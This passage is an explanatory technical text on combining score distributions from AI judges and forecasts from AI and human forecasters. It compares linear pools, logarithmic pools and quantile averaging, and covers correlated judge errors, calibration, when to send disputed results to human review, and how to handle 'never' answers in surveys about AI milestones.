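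$$P(k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

One grade can correspond to several tokens, for example with and without a leading space. For yes-or-no verdicts, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that express the same verdict. It also examines a commercial service that reveals only the 20 most likely tokens. A grade missing from such a list has a small unknown probability, which software may wrongly record as zero.

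If a service doesn't return probabilities, the developer can estimate them, less precisely, by running the judge many times and counting the grades. With 20 runs, an estimated probability of 20% has a standard error of 9 percentage points, and a grade with a true probability of 5% has a 36% chance of never appearing.

When a judge writes out its reasoning before scoring, its final probabilities also vary with the reasoning it happens to write. Averaging those probabilities over several runs gives a linear pool of the runs.

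### Using one judge's whole distribution

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether using a judge's distribution over grades improves accuracy. Four judges had to identify the better of two responses. The mean of a judge's distribution was more accurate than its most likely grade in 92 of 120 comparisons.

Using the mean grade instead of the most likely grade seems to help mostly by breaking ties. When Llama-3.1-8B graded each response separately from 1 to 9, without written reasoning, it picked the better response 79.3% of the time using the mean and 72.2% using the most likely grade. Both responses had the same most likely grade in 35% of pairs. On those pairs, the mean was right 69% of the time, while ties were counted as half right, and this difference accounts for nearly all of the gap.

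The spread itself added little. Subtracting a measure of downside risk from each mean raised accuracy from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama and from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o.

The spread also depended heavily on the prompt. When GPT-4o explained its reasoning before grading, the average standard deviation of its grades fell from about 0.8 to 0.3 points on the 9-point scale. Accuracy was higher without written reasoning in 30 of the 40 comparisons where the judges gave scores and the researchers used the mean. The four models are old by current standards. Wang and colleagues also studied each judge on its own, so their results don't favour any rule for pooling judges.

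### Why the probabilities may be miscalibrated

A token probability describes how likely the judge is to write a grade, which may not match how often people would give that grade. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked four small models to grade the relevance of search results from 0 to 3. The models graded 45% to 67% of the passages higher than the human assessor did, depending on the model and dataset. They were also almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. On one dataset, Gemma-3-4B gave its chosen grade an average probability of 98.7% when it correctly called a passage relevant and 98.9% when it did so incorrectly.

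Lyu and colleagues compared AI judges' score distributions with the individual ratings that several people gave the same item. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 0.83 for distributions that don't overlap. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average distance over 14 benchmarks was 0.565. Adjusting only the judge's output reduced it to 0.377 at best, and a new method that adjusts the model's internal activations reduced it to 0.352. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so frontier judges may do better.

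Judges can also be consistently strict or lenient. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026), for example, Qwen2.5 consistently scored conversations too low. If a developer combines a strict judge with a lenient one in a linear pool, the difference in strictness shows up as uncertainty about the response.

*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) corrects such habits by matching quantiles. If 60% of a judge's grades are 4 or lower and 60% of human grades are 3 or lower, the judge's 4 becomes a 3. In tests with four judges and five datasets, this reduced the median earth mover's distance (the area between two CDFs) between the judges' grades and the human grades by about 30%. The correction changes the grades but keeps the probabilities attached to them, so a judge that puts 99% on one grade remains just as confident.

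### Two judges who disagree completely

Suppose judge A gives a response a grade of 1 with 80% probability and 2 with 20%, while judge B gives it 5 with 80% and 4 with 20%. The table shows the pooled results with equal weights.

| Pooled score | Linear pool | Quantile averaging | Logarithmic pool, constant 0.000001 | Logarithmic pool, constant 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0 | 33% | 32% |
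| 2 | 10% | 0 | 17% | 16% |
| 2.5 | 0 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 60% | 0.04% | 4% |
| 3.5 | 0 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 10% | 0 | 17% | 16% |
| 5 | 40% | 0 | 33% | 32% |
| Mean | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Standard deviation | 1.84 | 0.32 | 1.73 | 1.70 |

Suppose one judge puts 80% probability on grade 1 and 20% on grade 2, while another puts 20% on grade 4 and 80% on grade 5. The linear pool keeps some probability on all four grades. Quantile averaging instead averages the two judges' grades at each probability level. Those grades are 1 and 4 below the 20% level, 1 and 5 between 20% and 80%, and 2 and 5 above 80%, so the averages are 2.5, 3 and 3.5. This puts 60% of the probability on grade 3, which both judges ruled out.

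The logarithmic pool, which multiplies probabilities, is undefined here because every grade gets a probability of zero from at least one judge. Software avoids this by adding a small constant to every probability. The size of the constant makes little difference here because the two judges' distributions are mirror images.

The constant matters much more when the judges' smallest probabilities differ. Suppose A gives grades 3, 4 and 5 a probability of one in 10,000 each, while B gives grades 1, 2 and 3 a probability of one in 100 million each. The logarithmic pool then has a mean of 4.63 with no constant, 4.36 with a constant of 0.000001 and 3.04 with a constant of 0.001. The other two pools still have a mean of almost exactly 3. So the logarithmic result depends on probabilities too small for anyone to check and on a constant that programmers add for numerical convenience.

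### JudgeMoE and learned weights

*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) pools the score distributions of six judges with 7 to 12 billion parameters each. A small network, trained on human scores, sets the judges' weights for each response. The system then combines the distributions in a logarithmic pool, with an extra setting that sharpens the result, and takes the mean as the final score. The experiments used five datasets, each graded from 1 to 5 and from 1 to 10, which gives ten conditions. The table gives the average rank correlation with human scores.

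| Method | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 0.304 |
| Logarithmic pool, fixed weights based on judges' past errors | 0.341 |
| Best single judge | 0.341 |
| Logarithmic pool, learned weights | 0.383 |

Learned weights beat equal weights by 0.079, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.039 to 0.119. They beat the best single judge by 0.042, but that interval, −0.007 to 0.088, includes zero. The second comparison favored the single judge, because Liu and colleagues used the test results to pick the best judge separately for each condition. They later added six conditions without changing the design. Over all 16 conditions, learned weights beat the best single judge by 0.039 on average and did better in 12.

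Weak judges can make a logarithmic pool much worse. For translations graded from 1 to 5, an equal-weight pool of six judges had a correlation of 0.002 with the human scores, while the best single judge had 0.141. Two of the judges had negative correlations, and removing the worse one raised the pool's correlation to 0.039. A pool of only the two judges that did best on separate validation data reached 0.147.

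The paper reports results for the linear pool only in the appendix, and only with learned weights rather than equal ones. In the cleanest comparison, Liu and colleagues tried each pool with two kinds of weighting network. The linear pool scored 0.362 with one network and 0.383 with the other, compared with 0.375 and 0.407 for the logarithmic pool. These scores aren't comparable with those in the table above because they come from a separate training run. The paper did not test quantile averaging.

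JudgeMoE is evidence that multiplying probabilities can rank responses slightly better than averaging them, at least when the weights are learned. Testing quantile averaging as well would not have helped to choose between it and the linear pool, because with the same weights both give every response the same mean and therefore the same rank correlation.

### When adding judges helps

More judges help less if they make the same mistakes. If $n$ judges' errors have the same variance and an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, averaging them reduces error as much as averaging

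$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges would. However many judges the developer adds, this number can't exceed $1/\bar\rho$.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested open-weight and frontier judges. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels for online shops. The last row gives the formula's result for the error correlation in JudgeMoE.

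| Judges | Mean error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five open-weight models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
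| Six small models (Liu and colleagues) | 0.78 | 1.2 |

Using different companies' models doesn't reliably solve the problem. In SynthAVE, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. But Kohli found only a small difference, and the three most correlated pairs of judges there all came from different families. The three frontier judges in the table were right about 92% of the time on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known better answers, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

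Flaws in the human labels may explain some of this correlation. If a label is wrong or arbitrary, every judge that disagrees with it appears to make the same error.

A panel sometimes beats its best member and sometimes does worse. Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of items in one language-inference test, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, but did clearly worse than the best judge on two other datasets (77.7% against 84.2%, and 88.7% against 91.2%). SynthAVE's panel outperformed every individual judge. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for software specifications, using the majority of nine AI judgments instead of a single one raised agreement with one human reviewer from 91.3% to 92.4% and with the other from 88.5% to 89.7%.

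Panels seem to gain most when the judges are individually weak or make different kinds of errors. Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) found in *Debatable Intelligence* that combining three weak judges of debate speeches helped slightly, while combining strong ones had no effect. In Hossain and colleagues' results on a safety dataset, a majority vote of six frontier judges was right on 67.3% of pairs, and adding five less accurate open-weight judges raised this to 71.3%. On RewardBench, the same addition raised accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three frontier judges in the table reached 93.3%.

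Asking the same model repeatedly is less promising. Qu, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer*, built panels from GPT-4 or Llama-3.3-70B and found that the judges in a panel tended to be either nearly all correct or nearly all wrong. Adding judges barely changed the majority vote's error rate.

Replacing a panel with a single larger model can be better than enlarging the panel. Across four test conditions, the larger model DeepSeek-V3.2 had an average rank correlation of 0.571, compared with 0.497 for JudgeMoE, and scored higher on three of the four. By Liu and colleagues' estimate, it also needed about 30% less computation than JudgeMoE's six small judges.

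A linear pool can also understate uncertainty when judges share errors. Suppose six judges are right on average, and their errors have equal variances and the correlation of 0.78 found in JudgeMoE. The expected variance among their six scores for an item is then only 19% of one judge's error variance, while the error variance of their average is 81% of it. A linear pool would be far too narrow if its spread came only from this disagreement, and quantile averaging would leave out even that.

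### Which results should go to a person

The response that judges A and B graded should go to a human reviewer, because the linear pool gives a 50% chance of a score of 2 or less and a 50% chance of 4 or more. Quantile averaging would hide this disagreement, since its result looks like a fairly confident 3. A developer who uses quantile averaging for the final score should therefore use the judges' separate distributions to decide which responses need review.

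The earth mover's distance suits measuring disagreement between two judges because it accounts for the order of the grades. It is 3.6 out of a maximum of 4 for A and B, but only 1 when one judge is certain of a 4 and the other of a 5. Multiplying the probabilities would treat both pairs as complete contradictions.

The linear pool can also have two peaks when the judges agree. If each judge gives 50% to a grade of 1 and 50% to a grade of 5, the distance between the judges is zero, but the pool still has peaks at 1 and 5. This response needs review too, and the reviewer should check whether the grading instructions are ambiguous. A response also needs review if the judges agree on a sizeable chance of an unacceptable grade, such as 30% for a 2 when the developer tolerates only 10%.

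Disagreement among judges can signal that the panel's answer is wrong. In Kohli's results, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was right on only 63.1%. Having people review every disputed item would have covered about 90% of the panel's errors, but it would have meant checking 68% of the items. A developer can use a measure such as the earth mover's distance to rank items by disagreement, then review the most disputed first until the budget runs out.

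No measure of disagreement would have caught the 29 items on which all nine judges gave the same wrong answer. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that judges agreed with one another more than with people. So developers should also send reviewers a random sample of the responses the judges agree on, especially if all the judges are frontier models.

### Testing whether the spread is right

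Rank correlation uses one number for each response and compares only the order of the responses. It gives the linear pool and quantile averaging the same result even when one puts the chance of a grade of 2 or less at 50% and the other puts it at zero. It also misses errors of scale. Sternlicht and colleagues found that strong judges ranked debate speeches much as people did but gave lower grades. One judge's average for speeches by the old language model GPT-2 was about 1.5, almost two points below the human average. The corrections that Subasic and colleagues tested brought judges' grades closer to human grades but left the median rank correlation at 0.494.

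Comparing the overall distribution of a pool's grades with that of human grades is not enough either. A pool that gave every response the overall human distribution would match perfectly without distinguishing good responses from bad ones.

A proper test has several people rate each response and scores the pool against each rating separately. Lyu and colleagues use the ranked probability score, which is the CRPS for whole-number grades. Quantile averaging can produce half grades, so comparing the two pools requires the full CRPS. For judges A and B, the scores are as follows (lower is better).

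| Human rating | Linear pool | Quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 5 | 1.02 | 1.84 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.04 |

The linear pool does better if people are as divided as the judges, while quantile averaging does better if most people give the response a 3. The developer needs to average such scores over hundreds of responses, and should also check the probabilities that matter for decisions. For example, among responses that the pool gives about a 30% chance of a 2 or less, about 30% of the human ratings should be 2 or less.

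Averaging the human ratings first can reverse the result. Suppose a response divides people as much as it divides the judges, and one person rates it 1 while another rates it 5. Their average is 3, so quantile averaging looks almost perfect. Similarly, *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that combining human ratings into one label makes AI judges appear to match or surpass people. The average is the right target only if the decision depends on people's average opinion, and measuring it accurately then takes many raters per response.

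No published test seems to have compared the two pools on AI judges using individual ratings in this way. Such a test would take little work, because 11 of Lyu and colleagues' benchmarks already have several human ratings per item on an ordered scale, and a developer can save each judge's distributions once and pool them by both rules.

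## Pooling AI and human forecasters

Human and AI forecasters answer a yes-or-no question with a single probability, so quantile averaging is not an option. If the question is how much or when, each forecaster can give a full distribution, and the user has to choose between the linear pool and quantile averaging. Researchers have often compared pooling rules for AI forecasters on yes-or-no questions, but hardly ever on numeric ones.

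### Averaging probabilities or log odds

For a yes-or-no question, the linear pool is the ordinary average of the probabilities. The main alternatives are the median and the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4. Taking the geometric mean of the odds is the same as averaging their logarithms, the log odds:

$$\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = \sum_i w_i \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

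This is the logarithmic pool for a yes-or-no event, so a single extreme probability can change the result a lot. That helps if forecasters give extreme probabilities only when they have strong evidence.

The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the linear pool, partly because averaged probabilities for a complete set of mutually exclusive events always add up to 100%, while averaged log odds can give probabilities that don't. Suppose exactly one of three events will happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. Averaging log odds gives each event about 32.5%, so the total is less than 100%. Rescaling makes each probability one third, but then the probability of the first event depends on whether anyone asked about the other two.

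The essay also describes a case in which the average is exactly right because one expert has all the useful information and nobody can tell which one. It adds that an unreliable source can move an average of ten probabilities by at most 10 percentage points, but can move an average of log odds without limit.

Readers of the essay replied with counterexamples. Suppose nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and the tenth person puts it at one in 10. The average is an absurd 1%, while averaging log odds gives about one in 20 million. But the same ten people could give the same numbers for the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine judge only by the length of the sequence, and the tenth has found it in every known variant of the Covid virus. Here the average is much closer to the truth, so we can't tell from the numbers alone which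 method will be more accurate.

Neither rule is right when forecasters have independent evidence. Suppose two experts start at 50%, find separate evidence against an event, and each arrive at 25%. Each expert's evidence is 3 to 1 against the event, so together it is 9 to 1 against, which gives a probability of 10%. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of the odds all give 25%. Analysts sometimes correct for this by extremizing, which means multiplying the averaged log odds by a factor above 1 to push the result away from 50%. However, if both experts had started at 10% and still arrived at 25%, their evidence would favour the event and the combined probability would be 50%, so extremizing would move the pooled forecast in the wrong direction, below 25%.

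### Averaging several runs of one AI system

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several language model agents search the news separately and each give a probability. On ForecastBench, a public set of forecasting questions, the system's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The table gives the Brier score for different ways of combining ten runs. This score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for "yes" and 0 for "no"), so lower is better. It equals the CRPS for a yes-or-no forecast.

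| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run chosen at random | 0.1182 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.1142 |
| Mean | 0.1140 |
| Median | 0.1138 |
| Average log odds, extremized | 0.1085 |
| Mean, extremized | 0.1076 |

Averaging ten runs clearly helped, but using the median or a trimmed mean instead made almost no difference, probably because the runs were close together. Averaging lowers the squared error by the variance among the forecasts, so a reduction of 0.0042 implies that runs typically differed from their mean by about 6 percentage points. On a harder set of questions, most of the benefit came from the first five runs.

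Extremizing affected the score more than the choice of averaging method did. Alur and colleagues found that language models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50%, so they multiplied the log odds by $\sqrt{3}$, a factor taken from earlier theoretical work. This turns 60% into 67% and 90% into 98%. Extremizing improved the mean's score by 0.0064, while choosing between averaging probabilities and averaging log odds before extremizing changed the score by only 0.0009.

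A language model asked to combine the ten forecasts scored 0.1168, worse than their mean, because it gave too much weight to outliers. A model that could run new searches to settle the disagreements scored 0.1125, better than the mean. Some of the disagreements therefore arose because one run had found or misread a fact, and a further search could resolve them.

### Mixing different models

A second forecast from the same model may improve a pooled forecast less than one from a different model. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested five models on 113 yes-or-no questions and scored nearly every way of dividing five forecasts among them. The best combination used two forecasts from a model fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

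Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model, but its forecasts differed most usefully from the others. Without it, the best possible team scored about 1.7 points lower on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because each could largely replace the other. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, since the researchers chose and scored the best team on the same questions.

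In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared averages of probabilities with averages of log odds on a much larger scale. They divided 70 AI forecasters into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 shared ForecastBench questions. In every group, they found the most accurate forecaster and tested whether pairs of weaker ones could match it. The table covers all 1,121 pairs.

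| Rule | Pairs that matched or beat the group's best forecaster | Pairs that matched or beat both members |
|---|---|---|
| Average probabilities, equal weights | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Average log odds, equal weights | 4.6% | 61.5% |
| Combine probabilities, learned weights | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Combine log odds, learned weights | 7.5% | 91.2% |

With equal weights, the two rules performed similarly, though averaging log odds came within 5% of the best forecaster's score slightly more often (33.5% of pairs versus 30.8%). Learning the weights on separate questions made the linear rule much better. These weights did not have to sum to one, so the linear rule could lower every probability if the models' probabilities of "yes" were too high. This may explain part of its advantage, although Peng and colleagues found that recalibrating single models could not generally explain the gains.

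Adding more models did not help much. With learned linear weights, at least one pair matched or beat the best forecaster in 11 of the 16 groups, at least one trio did so in 12, and teams of four or five did so in 11. In *ForecastGym* (2026), another benchmark, the mean forecast of four models had a Brier score of 0.219 and the median forecast 0.215, while the best single model scored 0.217.

### Adding AI forecasts to a human market

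The price in a prediction market is already a pooled human forecast, so a user can average it with an AI forecast. Alur and colleagues tested this on 1,610 questions from actively traded markets. The market scored 0.111 and the AI system 0.126 (lower is better), but a weighted average with about one third of the weight on the AI scored 0.106. The AI system was less accurate overall, but its forecasts contained some information that the price did not reflect.

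In *ForecastGym*, by contrast, adding the models made the forecast slightly worse. The market alone scored 0.176, and a blend with 20% of the weight on the models scored 0.179. These models were much further behind the market, which may be why even a small weight was too much. A user therefore needs to compare an AI forecaster's past accuracy with the market's before deciding how much weight to give it.

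The forecasting platform Metaculus, which collects human forecasts without a market, bases its community prediction on the median of users' forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones. AI systems that answer the same kinds of question pool forecasts in different ways. Aitchison and colleagues averaged the probabilities and then limited the result to between 5% and 95%. Peng and colleagues cite earlier work in which the median forecast of twelve language models was about as accurate as a human crowd's.

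### How AI systems state and combine numeric forecasts

A recent example of numeric forecasting is the system described by Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*. It reports quantiles, such as the median and the 10% and 90% points, but it does not get them by pooling complete forecasts. A language model reads each piece of evidence separately and describes what it implies about the quantity as a normal distribution. The system then multiplies these distributions together with a starting distribution, or prior. Without the system's extra weights, the result is a normal distribution with

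$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_0^2} + \sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \mu = \sigma^2\Big(\frac{\mu_0}{\sigma_0^2} + \sum_i \frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2}\Big),$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ describe the prior.

Suppose the prior has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and two reports imply means of 110 and 130, each with a standard deviation of 10. Multiplying the three distributions gives a mean of 118 and a standard deviation of 6.7. With equal weights, quantile averaging would give a standard deviation of 13.3, and the linear pool would give 18.9. Multiplying is correct if the reports are independent evidence about the same number. If both reports repeat one press release, multiplying counts the same evidence twice.

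LEAP therefore keeps only one item from each group that shares a source. Without this step, the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.088 to 0.158. On questions with a list of possible answers, the only ones the Brier score covers, LEAP scored better than a linear pool (0.206 compared with 0.239). The comparison did not include quantile averaging, so it does not show which of the two basic rules is better for numeric forecasts.

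Some systems produce only one number per run. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) ran a language model 100 times on each series of numbers to estimate its distribution for the next one. They then trained small networks to predict that distribution's quantiles from the model's internal activations, which avoids the repeated runs. Collecting the answers from repeated runs into one distribution is better than averaging them, which gives a single number and discards the spread. But the spread shows only how much the model's answers vary, which may be much less than its typical error.

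### Intervals that are too narrow

Language models are overconfident when they state numeric intervals. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions about quantities such as the 2025 silver supply deficit, and let them search a collection of news articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with intervals that contained 79.1% of the true values, and DeepSeek v3.2 did worst, with 61.5%. Coverage was lowest for very large quantities, where most models' intervals contained less than 65% of the true values. Newer models may do better.

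On yes-or-no questions, Alur and colleagues had to correct the opposite fault, forecasts that were not confident enough. Extremizing makes those forecasts more confident, whereas these numeric intervals need to be wider. The two studies used different models and questions, but a developer should not assume that one correction suits both kinds of forecast.

If the errors are normally distributed and centred on zero, coverage of 79.1% means the intervals should be 1.3 times as wide, and 61.5% means 1.9 times. The earlier variance formulas show how much the forecasts must disagree for each pool to have the right width. Suppose each forecast states a standard deviation of 10 but its errors have a standard deviation of 13.1, which matches the best model's coverage. The linear pool then has the right variance if the forecasts' means have a standard deviation of 6 around their average, and quantile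 averaging has the right variance if that standard deviation is 8.5. Below 6, both pools are too narrow. For the worst model, these thresholds are about 11 and 16.

Repeated runs of one model may not differ much, since they share its training and often its evidence. If so, the developer has to use past errors to widen the pooled forecast, whichever rule produced it. The possible answers to many of these questions also span several orders of magnitude, so averaging quantiles on a logarithmic scale usually makes sense. Qin and Andriushchenko used logarithms in their main score for the same reason.

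### The closest test of the two rules

There seems to be no published comparison of the linear pool and quantile averaging for numeric forecasts by language models. The closest test uses time series models, which predict future values from past ones. In *A Verifier from the Past*, Choudhry, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) gave one model several versions of the same history, for example with older data removed. They kept up to three versions that had led to better forecasts than the original history on earlier parts of the series, and pooled the forecasts from those versions with the forecast from the original.

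For the Chronos-2 model, the CRPS relative to a simple seasonal forecast was 0.4830 without pooling, 0.4780 with quantile averaging and 0.4778 with the linear pool. Nearly all the gain came from selecting and combining the forecasts rather than from the choice of rule. But the forecasts consisted of nine quantiles from 10% to 90%, so the test could not detect a difference in the tails, where the two rules usually differ most.

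Choudhry and colleagues also tried switching rules for each forecast, using the linear pool when the forecasts disagreed strongly and quantile averaging otherwise. This gave a slightly worse average CRPS of 0.4796, but it improved on the unpooled forecast in more of the test datasets, and its worst result was less bad. The switching version also selected its forecasts by a different score, so the switch may not have caused these differences.

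A similar test for language models would need several runs of several models, with many quantiles from each run. QuantSightBench has suitable questions, but a single 90% interval per question leaves too much of the distribution unspecified.

### When the event may never happen

Questions about dates pose a problem that most numeric questions don't, because the event may never happen, which is in effect an infinite date. Suppose one forecaster gives "never" a 30% chance and another gives it no chance. The linear pool averages the probabilities and gives 15%. Quantile averaging gives 30%, because the first forecaster's date is infinite above the 70% level, and averaging it with any other date still gives an infinite date.

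However many forecasters there are, quantile averaging gives "never" the highest probability that any of them gave it. If 99 people are sure that an event will happen and one gives "never" a 60% probability, quantile averaging also gives it 60%, so the pool has no median date. The linear pool gives "never" 0.6%.

Changing the scale does not solve the problem. Averaging the reciprocal of the waiting time turns "never" into zero instead of infinity. In the two-forecaster case, the average above the 70% level is half the second forecaster's reciprocal, which is a finite date. The pool therefore gives "never" the lowest probability that anyone gave it.

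| Rule | Pooled chance of "never" |
|---|---|
| Linear pool | 15% |
| Quantile averaging of waiting times | 30% |
| Quantile averaging of reciprocal waiting times | 0% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 0% |

Replacing "never" with a distant date is no better, because the averaged quantile then depends on which date the analyst picks. Suppose the first forecaster gives the event a 2% chance in each of the next 35 years, and the second gives it 5% in each of the next 20. The first forecaster's chances add up to only 70%, so their 80% point is "never", while the second's is 16 years. If the analyst counts "never" as 1,000 years, the averaged 80% point is 508 years. If the analyst counts it as 10,000 years, the average is 5,008. The linear pool's 80% point is 30 years in both cases.

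A better method is to pool the two parts of the forecast separately. The analyst first pools the probabilities that the event will ever happen, using a rule for yes-or-no questions, and then the forecasters' dates for the event, assuming it happens. Averaging the probabilities gives an 85% chance that the event will happen. If it does, the first forecaster's dates spread evenly over 35 years and the second's over 20, so quantile averaging spreads them evenly over 27.5 years. The pooled probability that the event has happened reaches 50% after 16 years and never exceeds 85%.

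Analysts also need to distinguish "never" from "later than the forecast covers". Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025), in *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, combined two forecasts of the first hard freeze of the season in Norway and nearby areas. One covered 122 days and the other 46. Some simulated winters reached the end of the forecast without a freeze, which meant only that the freeze would come later.

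The four rules that Cunen and colleagues studied all combine probabilities or hazards rather than averaging dates. A hazard is the chance that an event happens on a given day if it has not happened before. Their hazard rule uses both forecasts for the days that both cover and only the longer forecast after that, so it doesn't require inventing dates for simulations that ended too soon.

### Reading surveys about AI milestones

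Surveys on when AI will reach a milestone, such as doing every job better than people, face the same problem, because some respondents may think it will never happen. The form of the question also affects which pooling rule is convenient. Averaging respondents' probabilities that AI will reach the milestone by 2040 gives a point on the linear pool, while averaging the years by which they think the chance reaches 50% gives a point on the quantile average.

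The two forecasters above have median dates 25 and 10 years away. Quantile averaging gives a pooled median of 17.5 years, while the linear pool, which averages their probabilities, reaches 50% after 14.3 years. The linear pool gives a 70% chance that the event happens within 20 years, and quantile averaging gives 57%. A reader comparing two surveys that used different methods could mistake this difference for a change in expert opinion.

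A third option is to use the median respondent's answer, which largely avoids the choice between averaging probabilities and averaging dates. The median date also stays finite if only a few people answer "never". But the median can hide a minority view, so a reader who cares about an unusually early date should also look at the individual answers.

Two surveys with the same answers can publish different dates if they process those answers differently. Before using a published date, a reader should find out whether it comes from averaged probabilities, averaged dates or a median. The reader should also check how the survey treated "never" and how it filled in each person's distribution between the few points they gave.

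### Repeated runs and different forecasters

If the same model gives different answers to the same question and evidence, most of the variation is sampling noise, which suits quantile averaging. Different models or people may have different information or assumptions, which favours the linear pool. Separate runs of an AI system that searches for its own evidence fall between these cases, because they share a model but may find different evidence. If one run finds a decisive article that the others miss, the user should check the article and update the forecast, because averaging would give the article too little weight.

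When a user has several runs of several models, it makes sense to average the quantiles of each model's runs first and then mix the results across models, as with the epidemic models that shared assumptions. Suppose five runs of one model give normal distributions with means of 94, 97, 100, 103 and 106, one run of another model gives a normal distribution with a mean of 140, and all six have a standard deviation of 10. A linear pool of the six runs has a mean of 107, because the first model gets five sixths of the weight just for having more runs. Averaging the quantiles of the first model's five runs gives a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Mixing that result equally with the second model's forecast gives a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 22.

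Equal weights are still a poor choice if the second model is much less accurate, or if several models are close copies of one another. Aitchison and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were nearly interchangeable despite coming from different companies, which suggests grouping models by how similar their past forecasts were rather than by company. People who rely on the same article or the same AI system may belong in one group too.

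For yes-or-no questions, the user can likewise average each model's runs first and then average across models. Whether to extremize the result, meaning push it closer to 0 or 1, depends on past calibration. Extremizing may help because forecasters hold independent information or hedge their answers, but ten similar answers from one model don't count as ten independent pieces of evidence.
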